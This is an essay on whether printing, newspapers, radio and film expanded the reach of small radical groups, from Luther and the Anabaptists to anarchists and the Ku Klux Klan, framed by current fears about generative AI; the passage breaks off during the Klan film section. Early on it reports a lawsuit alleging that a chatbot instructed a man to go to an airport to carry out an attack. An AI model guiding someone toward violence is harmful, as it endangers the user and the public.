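# Did new communication technologies expand the reach of small radical groups? The record from printing to generative AI

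## How to tell whether a medium helped a radical group

Small radical groups, meaning organisations or loose networks that reject the existing order and start with little popular support or power, have taken up new communication technologies since the printing press. Protestant reformers used pamphlets in the 1520s, supporters of Ayatollah Khomeini shared cassettes in the 1970s, and Islamic State posted propaganda on social media in the 2010s. Each new medium also brought warnings that fringe movements would win followers on a new scale. The current warning concerns generative AI, software that writes text, makes images and holds conversations. The New Republic makes the claim in the title of its article *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization*. In GZERO Media's *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization* (2026), Paul Ash argued that private conversations with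 a chatbot have fewer checks than other platforms. Ash works for the Christchurch Call Foundation, which brings governments, technology companies and civil society together against violent extremism online. The foundation has since tested 11 chatbots for the risk, according to Jankowicz's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (2026).

Historians and economists have measured the effects of several older media. Whether those measurements are relevant to chatbots depends on what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

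### Reach, agreement, recruitment, and violence or power

"Helped" can mean at least four things. Reach is the number of people who see or hear a group's message, whether or not they agree with it. Agreement is the number who come to accept the group's views. Recruitment is the step from hearing a message to joining, funding or acting for the group. Violence or power includes attacks as well as gains in parliamentary seats, offices and territory. Radicalization spans several of these, since it means coming to accept extreme views or to act on them. Accepting and acting need to be counted separately, because many people hold extreme opinions and never act on them.

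Suppose a party of 200 members prints a newsletter that 1,000 people read. It opens a website, and 50,000 people visit in the following year. Most of them are journalists, opponents, students and people who were just curious, and most of the rest already agreed with the party and used to read its newsletter. At the end of the year the party's reach has grown fiftyfold, but it still has 200 members, polls find no change in opinion, and nobody has attacked anyone. A forecaster who applied the old ratio of one member for every five readers to the new audience would have predicted 10,000 members. That forecast would have been wrong because people who go to some trouble to get a radical newsletter are far more likely to join than people who click on a link.

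Violence can also rise without recruitment. The main case in The New Republic is a Florida man who, according to his family's lawsuit, took instructions from Google's Gemini chatbot and went to Miami's airport to carry out an attack. No group had recruited him, so he would not appear in a count of any group's members. Votes are harder to classify. Voting by secret ballot involves little effort or risk, so a vote for an extremist party is better evidence of agreement than of recruitment, until the party has enough votes to take office.

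### The missing comparison

A group that grew while it used a new medium may have grown for other reasons. To tell whether the medium helped, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same group without it, and nobody can observe that counterfactual.

Comparing cities with and without a printing press can give a misleading measure of how much printing helped the Reformation. In *Printing and Protestants*, a statistical study of why some European cities turned Protestant, Rubin (2012) noted that the two groups differed before any press arrived. Cities that got a press tended to be larger, may have been more literate, and in some cases had more independence from princes. Any of these things could have made a city receptive to Luther, so it might have turned Protestant even without printing. The comparison could also understate the effect of the press. Rubin suspected that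 literate cities attracted printers but held more firmly to the Church, because so many literate people were churchmen.

Radical groups' rivals and the state used the same media. The Church was one of the early printers' biggest customers, ordering indulgences, papal bulls, liturgical books and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. Rubin therefore interprets his estimate as a net effect, the help the press gave the reformers minus the help it gave in keeping cities Catholic. The reformers' own pamphlets could have helped them a lot even where the net effect was zero. The net effect is probably more useful than the effect of the pamphlets alone to a government deciding whether to fear a medium that everybody will have.

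### Radio signals and hills

Researchers could avoid these problems by handing out presses or radios at random. Doing so to spread extremist propaganda would be unethical and impractical, so they look for natural experiments, in which an accident of geography or timing exposes some people but not others who are otherwise similar, and compare the two groups.

Hills create one such accident, because two villages at the same distance from a transmitter can have very different reception if a ridge stands in front of one of them. Crabtree and Kern (2018), in *Using Electromagnetic Signal Propagation Models for Radio and Television Broadcasts*, explain how social scientists estimate these differences. Engineering software predicts the signal strength at each point from a map of the terrain and the transmitter's position, antenna height, power and frequency. Researchers prefer this predicted signal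 to records of who listened, partly because such records seldom exist for dictatorships or the distant past, and partly because listeners choose their stations, so people who tuned in to a fascist speaker probably already leaned that way.

Signal also fades with distance, and broadcasters do not place their transmitters at random. Researchers therefore calculate the "free-space" signal that a place would receive if nothing stood in the way, and compare only places where it is about the same. The remaining differences in actual signal come from hills and the curvature of the Earth. In one fairly strict check in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, a study of the American radio priest Charles Coughlin, Wang paired neighbouring counties in the same state whose free-space signals nearly matched but whose actual signals differed by at least half a standard deviation.

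The design assumes that hills affect politics only through reception. Hill villages may also be poorer, more devout or farther from a railway, so many studies also hold elevation and ruggedness constant. A placebo test can give some reassurance by checking whether a station's signal predicts votes cast before people could receive it. If it does, something other than the broadcasts explains the link. Crabtree and Kern cite a study of the Russian television station NTV that passed this test. Signal strength in 1999 had no relation to votes in 1995, before the station was widely available.

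The method suits television and FM radio, whose waves travel mostly in straight lines, better than 1930s AM radio, whose waves also follow the ground and reflect off the upper atmosphere. Engineers designed the most common software, the Irregular Terrain Model, for frequencies above 20 megahertz, and Crabtree and Kern warn that it is somewhat less accurate outside its range. Wang used it for 1936 stations, which broadcast at far lower frequencies. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it was. Where researchers have no data on listening, they can estimate only the effect of having a station available, which will be weaker than its effect on the people who tuned in.

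### Distance from Mainz

An instrumental variable affects who gets a medium and affects the outcome only through that medium. The best-known example in the history of printing is distance from Mainz, the German city where Johannes Gutenberg invented his press around 1450. Casting movable type required a particular mix of alloys, which a small circle of printers kept secret. Gutenberg's apprentices and business partners carried the craft outward, and cities nearer Mainz were more likely to get a press. Rubin used distance to predict which cities would have a press by 1500, then tested whether the predicted presses, rather than the actual ones, were associated with Protestantism. This excludes differences in access to presses that arose because printers were drawn to cities where people could read.

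Distance from Mainz can be used to estimate the press's effect on religion only if two assumptions hold. Distance must have influenced where presses went, which can be tested with data. It must also have affected religion only through the press, which researchers can only argue for. To support the second assumption, Rubin showed that distance from Mainz did not predict which cities had a bishop or free imperial status, and he held constant the distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where Luther and Zwingli worked.

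Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, disputes both points. Printers had set up in more than 120 cities across 12 present-day countries by 1480, so distance from Mainz ought to have mattered little by 1500. Economists use distance from Wittenberg in the same way to predict Protestantism. Zhao reran an earlier researcher's analysis with 25 other places instead of Wittenberg, and 24 gave statistically significant results, including Rome and Vienna, the seat of the Catholic Habsburgs. Zhao also simulated an imaginary country in which one point determined the outcome, and distance from another, irrelevant point was still significant in 94 percent of trials. The simulated outcome contains no random noise, which makes significance easy to reach, so the test with Rome and Vienna is more troubling. That test concerns Wittenberg, but the doubt extends to Mainz by analogy, because nearby cities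 are alike in so many ways that almost any variable drawn from a map will correlate with something.

Even a valid instrumental variable estimates the effect of printing only for cities where having a press depended on where Gutenberg lived. It doesn't measure the effect in a major trading centre, which would have had a press anyway.

### Before and after, here and there

Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. Suppose a radical party's vote share rises from 4 to 9 percent in towns where a new station can be heard, and from 3 to 6 percent in towns beyond its range. The party gained five points in the covered towns and three in the others, so the station's estimated effect is two points. Lasting differences between the towns, such as religion or wealth, cancel out.

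The method assumes that support would have followed parallel trends in both sets of towns without the station. This assumption fails if a slump closes factories only in the covered towns, or if a broadcaster opens stations where support is already rising. Researchers look for such problems in earlier years, as Wang did by estimating the relation between Coughlin's 1936 signal and the vote in every presidential election from 1912 to 1944. Parallel trends in the past make the assumption more believable, but this check would miss a shock that arrives in the same year as the station.

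The three designs compare places, so they miss any effect that is the same everywhere, a limitation that matters more for the internet than for radio. If newspapers and gossip about a broadcast make a movement famous throughout a country, the unexposed towns change too, and the estimate is too low.

### The persuasion rate

Studies of pamphlets, radio and social media report their results in different units. To compare them, economists often use the persuasion rate, the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whom it moved to the behaviour measured. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence on advertising, campaigning and the news media, give the formula, which in words is:

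**persuasion rate = (change in behaviour ÷ change in exposure) × 1 ÷ (share not already convinced)**

In an invented example, a radical party wins 12 percent of the vote in towns that receive its station well and 10 percent in similar towns that don't. Half the people in the first group of towns listen, compared with a tenth in the second. The difference in vote share is 0.02, the difference in listening is 0.40, and the share of people not already convinced is about 0.90. Dividing 0.02 by 0.40 gives 0.05, and dividing that by 0.90 gives roughly 0.056. The station therefore won over between five and six of every hundred listeners who would otherwise have voted for another party.

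That figure is uncertain. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, showed that the usual formula does not in general give the persuasion rate of any actual population, because people who listen only when reception is good may differ from everyone else. In the published version, they add that the formula often overstates the true rate. They also derived limits on the rate for the whole population. For the invented towns, those limits are about 2 percent and 62 percent. Even that range assumes that the message never dissuades anyone, which is easier to accept for a reminder to vote than for fascist or jihadist propaganda.

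Guesses about exposure matter as much. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric on Twitter, reports a persuasion rate of 0.94 percent if every user could have seen the messages and about 9.45 percent if only a tenth could, although the effect on behaviour is the same in both cases. A high persuasion rate can also go with a tiny overall effect. In a hypothetical example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing raises turnout by only one percentage point, but its persuasion rate is 50 percent because the letters reached a tenth of voters and four-fifths would have voted anyway. For a radical group, the total number of people persuaded often matters more than the rate, and that total also depends on reach.

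### Measuring the alarm

Contemporary alarm means what officials, scholars and the press of the time said the new medium would do. It has risen and fallen over the years. DellaVigna and Gentzkow note that the American journalist Walter Lippmann, writing in 1922 after the propaganda campaigns of the First World War, saw citizens as largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders. By 1960 researchers commonly thought that mass communication had "minimal effects" and mostly reinforced what people already believed. More recent work has found stronger effects in some settings.

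Two questions apply to each period from the Reformation to the present. The first is whether the medium measurably increased agreement with the group, recruitment, or the group's violence or power, compared with what would have happened without it. The second is whether the help was as large as people feared. Greater reach alone does not count as measurable help, since almost any new medium increases it. Where nobody has studied what would have happened without the medium, the answer is unknown rather than no.

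Comparing how much a medium helped a group with how much officials feared it would takes more interpretation. Alarmed officials rarely gave numbers, so the comparison has to start from the outcome they predicted. A gain of three points at one election would confirm a minister's prediction that a party would win more votes, but not a prediction of revolution. Governments also censored pamphlets, took over stations and closed accounts, and a danger they averted can later look like one that never existed. The comparison therefore has to account for who decided what the medium carried, and for the selection bias that arises because historians prefer to study groups that succeeded. Without both, the cases cannot supply a fair base rate, the starting estimate of how often a new medium leads to the outcome people feared.

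## Printing, the Reformation and the radical sects, 1517–1660

Andrew Pettegree's *Print and the Reformation* counts 615 editions of Martin Luther's works in circulation by April 1521, when Luther came to Worms to answer for them before the princes of the Holy Roman Empire. A month later Emperor Charles V issued the Edict of Worms, which outlawed Luther, forbade anyone to shelter him, offered a reward for his capture, and banned the printing, sale and reading of his books. It also required printers to get approval from the local bishop and a university's theologians before publishing anything about the faith.

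Other rulers adopted the idea of approving books in advance. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index of forbidden books in 1559, and the Church published a revised version in 1564. In England the Crown gave the Stationers' Company, the guild of the London book trade, the right to search for illegal presses, and the court of Star Chamber limited the number of printers. That system collapsed in 1641, the year before the civil war began, when Parliament abolished Star Chamber. Printers then produced many more pamphlets, and Parliament brought licensing back in 1643 without much success.

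The best-known warning about the sects from those years is *Gangraena*, which the Presbyterian minister Thomas Edwards published in three parts in 1646. Its first part lists 176 errors and blasphemies, which Edwards blamed on sixteen kinds of sectarian. Ministers around the country sent him stories of women who preached and soldiers who had baptised a horse. Edwards complained about print among other things, but his main aim was to stop Parliament from tolerating the sects, which he expected to destroy the national church and then the state.

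Charles feared that Luther would split the Church, and the Church did split. It is still unclear how much printing contributed to the split, or whether it helped groups weaker than Luther's in the same way.

### Presses and Protestant cities

Rubin recorded whether each of 756 cities in Central and Western Europe had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. In the raw data, 30 percent of the 178 cities with a press were Protestant by 1600, compared with 35 percent of the others. Presses tended to be in larger cities, which were, other things being equal, less likely to leave the Church.

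After controlling for population and other differences between cities, Rubin found that those with a press were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11 points more likely by 1600. His estimate for 1530 was practically zero, although the press should have mattered most when Luther's pamphlets were new. He suspected that the loyalty of literate printing cities to the Church was hiding the effect, so he used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. The estimates then rose to 52 points for 1530, 44 for 1560 and 29 for 1600. In the published version, Rubin describes the 1600 figure as a minimum.

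There are good reasons to doubt that it is one. The margin of error around the 1600 estimate runs from about 1 point to 56. Rubin's own test found no clear sign that the simpler 11-point estimate for that year was biased, so the larger estimate is not necessarily better. In another statistical model, which he reports in a footnote, the 1600 effect was negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Zhao's objection to using distances as instruments also applies.

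The comparison also leaves out much of Europe. Every city in Italy and Spain stayed Catholic, and every city in England and Scandinavia became Protestant, so these places cannot help to explain why one city converted and its neighbour did not. The estimates rest on between 200 and 361 cities, most of them in the Holy Roman Empire. Printing spread especially fast in Italy in the 1470s, but this design cannot treat Italy as evidence against the press's influence. Whether a city had a press by 1500 is also a crude measure, because Wittenberg, where the Reformation began, had no printer until 1502 and so counts as a city without a press.

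Presses probably made cities more likely to turn Protestant, though the effect could be modest or very large. Turning Protestant here means changing the city's official religion, which is a gain in political power rather than in agreement. Nobody knows what share of the inhabitants agreed with Luther by then.

### Printers who needed the money

The economists Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold looked at how many printers a city had, rather than whether it had any. Their *Media, markets and institutional change* (2015) used all known books and pamphlets printed in German-speaking Europe between 1454 and 1600 to measure how Protestant each city's output was. Cities with more competing printing firms in 1517, when Luther's first arguments appeared, went on to produce more Protestant material. Competition seems to have mattered most where city governments had the least autonomy.

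A city full of Protestant sympathisers might attract more printers, so the number of firms may partly reflect existing religious sympathies. In later work, *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) used the deaths of printers, which changed local competition for reasons unrelated to religion, and found the same pattern. They reported on the LSE Business Review blog that an additional firm in a city cut book prices by 25 percent, and that printers who could no longer compete on price looked for different things to print. They also found that cities where Protestant ideas spread most were more likely to pass laws setting up public schooling and poor relief.

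Printers' finances help explain why ideology had so little influence on what they printed. Pettegree points out that the Church's indulgence certificates, which promised donors remission of punishment for sin, were ideal work because they were single sheets printed on one side for one client, who paid cash. The Leipzig printer Melchior Lotter printed the manual for the indulgence campaign that offended Luther and, in 1518, the first Catholic attack on him. By the end of 1519, Lotter's son was running a press in Wittenberg that printed for Luther.

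Luther gave printers something they could sell. In the three years after the Ninety-five Theses he published 65 original works, about half of them under eight pages and many in German. A printer in another city needed only one copy to reset the text and have it on sale within two days. Wittenberg's printers produced 123 books between 1502 and 1516. From 1517 to 1546 they produced at least 2,721, about three million copies in all, and Luther wrote a third of the titles. Printing was very hard for an emperor to shut down because no single owner controlled it and most of the profit went to competing businessmen in other cities.

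### Letters, visits and students

Most cities that could get Luther's pamphlets did not turn Protestant quickly. *Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations* (Becker, Hsiao and colleagues, 2020) examines whether personal contact with Luther made the difference. It records which of 300 cities in the Empire had received a letter or visit from him, or had sent students to Wittenberg, by the end of 1522, just before any city formally adopted his reforms. By 1530, 36 percent of the cities with at least one such tie were Protestant, compared with 6 percent of those with none.

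Luther chose which cities to write to, and wealthy, well-connected places would have had more ties to him anyway. Becker and colleagues therefore controlled for city size, universities, bishops, presses and whether local printers had published Luther, among other things. A letter was still associated with a 14-percentage-point higher chance of being Protestant by 1530, a visit with 19 points, and a student with 10. Students who had enrolled before the Reformation began in 1517 made no difference, which suggests that students mattered because of what they learned from Luther and not because of where they came from. When the researchers also controlled for each city's position on the trade routes, the link with letters weakened and was no longer statistically significant on the simplest measure, while the links with visits and students held.

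Konstanz and Überlingen show how this could work. They are eight miles apart across a lake, were similar in size, governed themselves, and had no press in 1500. Konstanz even had a bishop. But Luther had exchanged letters with people there, and five of its young men studied at Wittenberg after 1517. One of them, Thomas Blarer, helped burn the papal bull against Luther, came home in 1523, and won a seat on the city council in 1525. Konstanz adopted the Reformation two years later. Überlingen sent no students, burned Luther's books, arrested visiting Lutheran preachers, and stayed Catholic.

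Becker and colleagues also simulated the spread of the Reformation across 328 cities, 68 of which had actually converted by 1530. They started with Wittenberg and six nearby cities, and assumed that a city would convert once two of its trading neighbours had. With trade ties alone, the Reformation never spread beyond those seven. With Luther's personal ties alone, it reached 68 cities only if 56 percent of his contacts succeeded, far above the 36 percent in the historical record. With trade and personal ties together, a success rate of 32 percent was enough. The simulations leave out pamphlets, so they cannot show whether letters and students mattered more than print. The researchers say the simulations are not proof of what happened.

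Wurpts, Corcoran and Pfaff found similar evidence in the Hanseatic League, the trading alliance of northern Europe. In *The Diffusion of Protestantism in Northern Europe*, they mapped the connections between the League's towns and found that the Reformation spread along them. Print carried the message almost everywhere, but towns were more likely to adopt the Reformation when somebody with local standing pressed for it.

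### Was Luther's a small radical group?

The Reformation is a precedent for fringe movements only if Luther led one. He rejected much of the existing order, but in 1517 he was already a professor with like-minded colleagues and an audience of students. His prince, Frederick of Saxony, was one of the emperor's electors. About 44 percent of the letters Luther wrote in these years went to Frederick's secretary, George Spalatin, who steered the prince towards protecting him. City councils later supported the Reformation too. Those of Strasbourg and Ulm brought in reforming preachers, and 50 of the 65 imperial cities accepted the Reformation at least for a time. Some councillors wanted the Church's property or an end to its tax exemptions. Meanwhile, the emperor, Charles V, needed men and money to fight the Ottoman Turks.

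So Luther's movement had powerful friends from an early stage, and its success is weak evidence about groups that had none. Becker and colleagues note that earlier reformers with similar complaints, such as Peter Waldo, John Wyclif and Jan Hus, lived before printing, and that their movements were crushed or survived as isolated sects. This understates the success of Hus's followers, who had the backing of much of the Bohemian nobility. Without printing, they defeated several crusading armies in the 1420s and early 1430s and won recognition for their form of communion in 1436.

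Printing did not favour Protestants everywhere. Pettegree argues that the natural affinity between print and Protestantism is "far more often assumed than demonstrated". Germany had many printing cities under many rulers. Elsewhere, Pettegree (2008) writes, production soon settled in a few major centres, and France had one of the largest industries in Europe. French books came mainly from Paris and Lyon, and in Paris the theologians and the high court could watch the printers closely. French reformers often had to print abroad and smuggle their books in. After Protestants put up posters attacking the Mass in 1534, King Francis I briefly banned printing altogether. Calvinist churches grew quickly in France in the 1550s, with pastors and books from Geneva, but they remained a minority, and France then went through decades of religious war.

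### The Anabaptists

The Anabaptists are a better example of a small radical group. They held that only people old enough to choose should be baptised, and many refused to swear oaths or bear arms, which set them against both Catholic and Protestant rulers. The movement began in Zürich in January 1525, less than eight years after the Ninety-five Theses, when German printers were busier than ever.

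Anabaptists used those printers. Balthasar Hubmaier, a former university theologian, had a press at Nikolsburg in Moravia that issued his tracts in 1526 and 1527. Hans Hut, who became one of the movement's most successful missionaries in southern Germany and Austria, had been a travelling bookseller, but he won converts mostly by walking from village to village, preaching to small groups and baptising them on the spot. The movement remained small compared with Luther's. On the order of ten thousand Anabaptists, over several generations, are named in court records for Switzerland, Austria and southern and central Germany. Many others surely escaped notice, but even a generous allowance for them would leave Anabaptists at well under one percent of the population.

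Rulers reacted as though the Anabaptists were a much larger group than they were. Zürich made rebaptism a capital crime in 1526 and drowned Felix Manz, one of the movement's founders, in January 1527. In 1529 the emperor and the princes extended the death penalty to the whole Empire. Authorities probably executed between 2,000 and 3,000 Anabaptists over the century.

Anabaptists took power only once, in Münster in north-western Germany. Bernhard Rothmann, a popular preacher backed by the guilds, won the city for Lutheranism and then moved towards adult baptism. Anabaptists won the council election of February 1534 and expelled residents who refused to join them. Their leaders sent letters and messengers to the Netherlands, calling believers to the new Jerusalem. Thousands set out, but Dutch officials stopped most of them. Under Jan van Leiden, a tailor who had himself proclaimed king, the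 city introduced common ownership and polygamy. Rothmann had pamphlets printed inside the walls to justify the regime and encourage risings elsewhere. No other city rose successfully, and the bishop's army retook Münster in June 1535.

Print helped Rothmann spread his case, but a popular preacher, organised guilds and an influx of believers into one city put the Anabaptists in charge. Neither the press nor their call for help brought an army to relieve them. Afterwards the surviving Anabaptists lasted best where a lord protected them, as in Moravia, or where they turned peaceful and kept quiet, as the followers of Menno Simons did in the Netherlands. The comparison with Luther is imperfect because Anabaptist doctrine required far more of converts and princes. Still, both movements had the press and only Luther's had a protector like Frederick, so it is hard to see the press as the deciding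 factor.

### Quakers and Ranters

In 1640s England, censorship was weak and the state was not trying to kill the sects, conditions the Anabaptists had seldom had. Edwards was right that the sects were spreading, but those who left their parish churches for separate congregations were probably never more than about one in twenty of the population. He was closer to the truth about their power, though they gained it through the army rather than mass conversion. Soldiers with sectarian sympathies helped to purge Parliament of its Presbyterians in December 1648, and the king was executed within weeks.

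The Quakers came after the sects in *Gangraena* and grew faster than any of them. They taught that an inner light could guide every person without clergy. They became a movement in north-western England in 1652, around the preacher George Fox, and by the early 1660s there were between 35,000 and 60,000 of them in a country of about five million. They also printed roughly 300 titles in their first few years.

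Quakerism usually spread through pairs of travelling preachers, who carried the tracts, sold them or gave them away at meetings, and left them behind as a reminder when they moved on. Margaret Fell kept the preachers in touch with each other by letter from her house, Swarthmoor Hall, and a common fund paid for their journeys and some of the printing. Nobody has compared districts that got the tracts with similar districts that got only the preachers, so the effect of print on Quaker recruitment is unknown.

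Parliament was still frightened of the Quakers. When one of them, James Nayler, rode into Bristol in 1656 in imitation of Christ's entry into Jerusalem, members debated for days whether to put him to death, then had him whipped, branded and bored through the tongue instead. In 1659 rumours spread that Quakers were about to take up arms. They never did, but some historians think the rumours helped persuade the gentry to welcome back the monarchy in 1660.

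The Ranters left much less evidence of themselves. Around 1650 a handful of writers, including Abiezer Coppe and Laurence Clarkson, argued that God was in all things and that acts such as swearing or adultery were no sin for a person who understood this. Parliament had Coppe's *A Fiery Flying Roll* burned and passed an act against blasphemy in August 1650. Over the following months, London printers sold lurid accounts of Ranter orgies. In *Fear, Myth and History* (1986), the historian J. C. Davis concluded that no Ranter movement had existed. He argued that the supposed leaders shared neither a theology nor an organisation, that the sensational press had invented the orgies, and that twentieth-century left-wing historians had revived the myth because they wanted a popular revolutionary tradition.

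Davis's critics, who included Christopher Hill and G. E. Aylmer, replied that there is evidence beyond the sensational pamphlets. Fox described meeting Ranters in prison in Coventry, other sects complained of losing members to them, and Clarkson later wrote about his time in a Ranter circle in London. Davis answered that these witnesses were hostile or, in Clarkson's case, writing ten years later as a convert to a different sect. The critics are probably right that Ranters existed, because so many unconnected people mention them. The two sides disagree less about the Ranters' numbers than their tone suggests. Hardly anyone now argues that they were a large, organised movement, and far more people must have read about Ranters than ever met one.

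The London bookseller Giles Calvert published an early work by the Ranter Coppe as well as many Quaker tracts, so both groups had access to the same trade in the same few years. The Quakers also had travelling preachers, regular meetings and money, all of which the Ranters lacked. The Quakers survived severe persecution after 1660, while the Ranters were gone within a few years.

### Witch-hunting manuals

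Print could also spread a persecuting idea among people who already held power. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and inquisitor whose campaigns Church authorities had obstructed, published *Malleus maleficarum*, a handbook on finding and convicting witches. Belief in witches was old, but Kramer argued that they were a satanic conspiracy and told secular judges how to try them, including by using torture and hearsay. Printers issued 14 editions by 1520 and another 15 between 1574 and 1620. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts tried about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

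In *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (2024), the sociologists Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao compared the dates of witch trials in 553 cities between 1400 and 1679 with the places and dates at which witch-hunting manuals appeared. They took account of climate, the strength of the state, religious rivalry and each city's trading connections. Cities tended to begin trials after printers had published manuals, and also after neighbouring cities had held trials. The sociologists conclude that magistrates learned the theory from books and then learned from nearby courts that others were acting on it. In Luther's case, too, contact with people who had already adopted an idea added to whatever print had done.

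The evidence here is weaker than for presses and Protestantism, because no accident of geography decided which cities got the manuals. Printers may have reissued *Malleus maleficarum* after 1574 because trials were already increasing and judges wanted it, and some persecution came before the book. But the mechanism is plausible, and it needs very few readers. A radical sect had to persuade thousands of people to risk their lives, whereas Kramer's theory had only to convince a city's magistrates, who had a court, a prison and an executioner. Where senior officials were sceptical, the same books did far less damage. Spain had printers too, but the Inquisition tightened its rules of evidence in 1614, after an inquisitor investigated a witch panic in the Basque country and found no proof of witchcraft. Its courts then all but stopped executing people for the crime.

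## Anarchist newspapers and a Ku Klux Klan film, 1880–1930

Printers in Luther's day printed pamphlets in editions of about a thousand. By the 1890s, steam-driven presses and cheap paper had given daily newspapers millions of readers, and by 1915 a single film could also draw millions. The owners of these media mostly wanted to sell copies and tickets, but they gave two radical movements enormous publicity. Anarchists remained a small minority in almost every country, while the second Ku Klux Klan enrolled several million Americans within about four years of starting to recruit seriously, then lost nearly all of them by 1930.

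### Propaganda of the deed

Anarchists wanted to replace the state and capitalism with voluntary communities. In the late 1870s some took up "propaganda of the deed", the idea that an attack on a ruler or a symbol of wealth would spread their message better than any pamphlet and move others to revolt. Many anarchists later rejected it. *Terrorism and the International Anarchist Movement* argues that the cause attracted attackers with strong psychological needs and little real connection to the organised movement.

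Anarchists outside Russia killed at least 160 people and injured about 500 between 1880 and 1914, or fewer than five deaths a year, according to Richard Bach Jensen's *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* (2009). Estimates by the historian Anna Geifman, which Jensen cites with some caution, imply that anarchists in Russia committed at least half of about 4,000 political murders there in 1906 and 1907, after the revolution of 1905 had broken much of the state's authority. Far fewer people could read in Russia than in France or Britain, so the size of the newspaper audience does not explain why anarchists killed more people there.

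Officials feared a conspiracy to kill every monarch and bring down the social order. They had some reason to worry about monarchs, since anarchists or former anarchists killed seven rulers and heads of government between 1894 and 1912. After an Italian anarchist stabbed Empress Elisabeth of Austria in Switzerland in September 1898, European governments held a secret conference in Rome, the first international meeting on terrorism. The French ambassador thought its final protocol worthless. But the police chiefs privately agreed to exchange more information, and the British delegate, Howard Vincent, claimed the conference had prevented attacks for a year and a half.

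Gaetano Bresci, an Italian silk worker living in Paterson, New Jersey, sailed home and shot King Umberto I in July 1900. Leon Czolgosz shot President William McKinley in September 1901. Congress responded in 1903 with a law that barred foreign anarchists from entering the United States and allowed their deportation, though it would not have applied to Czolgosz, who was born in Michigan.

Jensen calls anarchist terrorism "both a reality and an illusion". With one or two exceptions, no sizable conspiracy was behind the attacks. Newspapers helped create the illusion by linking unrelated events and calling almost any bomber an anarchist, including Indian nationalists who had little interest in anarchism. Governments and some would-be members believed in the worldwide movement that the newspapers described.

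### The movement's own papers

Anarchists also published their own papers. Jean Grave, a shoemaker who became one of the movement's leading editors, ran three in succession from 1883, first in Geneva and then in Paris. Bantman (2017), in *Jean Grave and French Anarchism*, puts their circulation at 1,500 copies early on and 18,000 at its peak, though several people may have read each copy. Around 1899 the publishers of the Paris daily *Le Petit Journal* claimed five million readers, according to the magazine *Overland*. Almost everyone in France who heard of anarchism must therefore have heard of it from hostile newspapers.

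In the United States the movement grew. Its main organisation had 5,000 members in 1886, according to Zimmer's *Immigrants against the State* (2015). That May somebody threw a bomb at police during a rally near Chicago's Haymarket Square, and eight policemen died in the explosion and the shooting that followed. Illinois hanged four anarchists the next year on very doubtful evidence. The executions gave the movement martyrs, and the number of anarchists nationwide rose. Zimmer thinks it probably passed 100,000 around 1910, still only about one American in 900.

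That figure is hard to use as evidence that the papers recruited anyone. Few anarchist groups kept membership lists, so Zimmer estimated the size of the movement mainly from the circulation of its periodicals, finding figures for 80 of the 235 titles he identified. An estimate made this way rises with circulation even if the papers recruited no one. Circulation is also an imprecise measure of membership, because some readers took several papers, others were only curious, and many lived abroad. The totals do agree with most other estimates, so they are believable as a rough size.

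Better evidence of recruitment comes from the lives of the immigrants who made up most of the movement. Zimmer found that most foreign-born anarchists took up their beliefs in America and only a handful brought them from Europe. Jensen reached nearly the opposite conclusion about emigrants in *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914* (2015), but he focused mainly on violence. Only about half of the Italian anarchists involved in violent acts had ever emigrated, and at most two of some two dozen became anarchists abroad. So American papers and meetings seem to have won people over to anarchism but led few of them to violence.

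One exception was the circle around Luigi Galleani, an Italian who edited the weekly *Cronaca Sovversiva* ("Subversive Chronicle") in New England. *Chronicling subversion*, a study of the paper, describes how it combined radical essays and art with ordinary community announcements, and how a militant movement grew among its readers. The government suppressed the paper in 1918, but by then its readers knew one another. In June 1919, Galleani's followers organised nearly simultaneous bombings in seven American cities. Several historians believe that one of them planted the bomb that killed 33 people on Wall Street in September 1920.

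### News and revenge

The clearest pattern in the anarchist attacks of the 1890s is revenge, though reports of one attack may have prompted others. In 1893 Spain executed Paulino Pallás for trying to kill a general in Barcelona. Weeks later another anarchist bombed the city's opera house, ostensibly in reprisal, and killed about twenty people. *Le Petit Journal* put a picture of the scene on the front of its illustrated supplement. In Paris the following year, Émile Henry bombed a café a week after the execution of Auguste Vaillant, who had thrown a bomb into the French parliament.

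News travelled along these chains of attacks, but an execution gave the next attacker a grievance, and the movement's own small papers would have reported the execution anyway. Czolgosz is a better example of imitation because he had followed newspaper reports of Bresci's attack closely and kept a clipping about it, though he already held radical opinions. Coverage probably influenced the choice of target and the timing of some attacks, but we cannot tell from these cases how many attacks there would have been if the newspapers had ignored the earlier ones.

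Italy came closest to trying this. Giovanni Giolitti, who dominated Italian politics after 1900, refused to pass special laws against anarchists. When a man tried to shoot the king in 1912, Giolitti avoided the word "anarchist" and kept the attacker's picture out of most newspapers. Anarchist violence almost disappeared from Italy in these years, but press silence alone does not explain the decline. Giolitti also let workers organise and strike, and the Italian police built a network of informers as far away as Buenos Aires. Spain continued to torture prisoners and suppress strikes, and anarchist bombings continued there. Britain had a huge popular press but very few attacks, and Jensen attributes the low number to strong trade unions, stable institutions and good detectives.

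### *The Birth of a Nation* on tour

The first Ku Klux Klan, a secret organisation of white Southerners, attacked Black politicians and their allies after the Civil War and had dissolved by the late 1870s. D. W. Griffith's 1915 film *The Birth of a Nation* portrayed its members as heroes who rescue white women from Black men. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) campaigned to have the film banned, warning that race relations were never the same in places that had shown it.

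Griffith's three-hour film needed special projectors and an orchestra, so companies of 50 to 100 people toured with it from town to town, as with Broadway plays. The best seats cost $2, forty times the price of an ordinary film. An estimated 10 million people saw it in the first two years. Desmond Ang (2023), in a paper also called *The Birth of a Nation*, searched digitised newspapers for advertisements and found that the tour reached 621 counties by the end of 1919. The only state it missed was Kansas, where the governor had banned the film.

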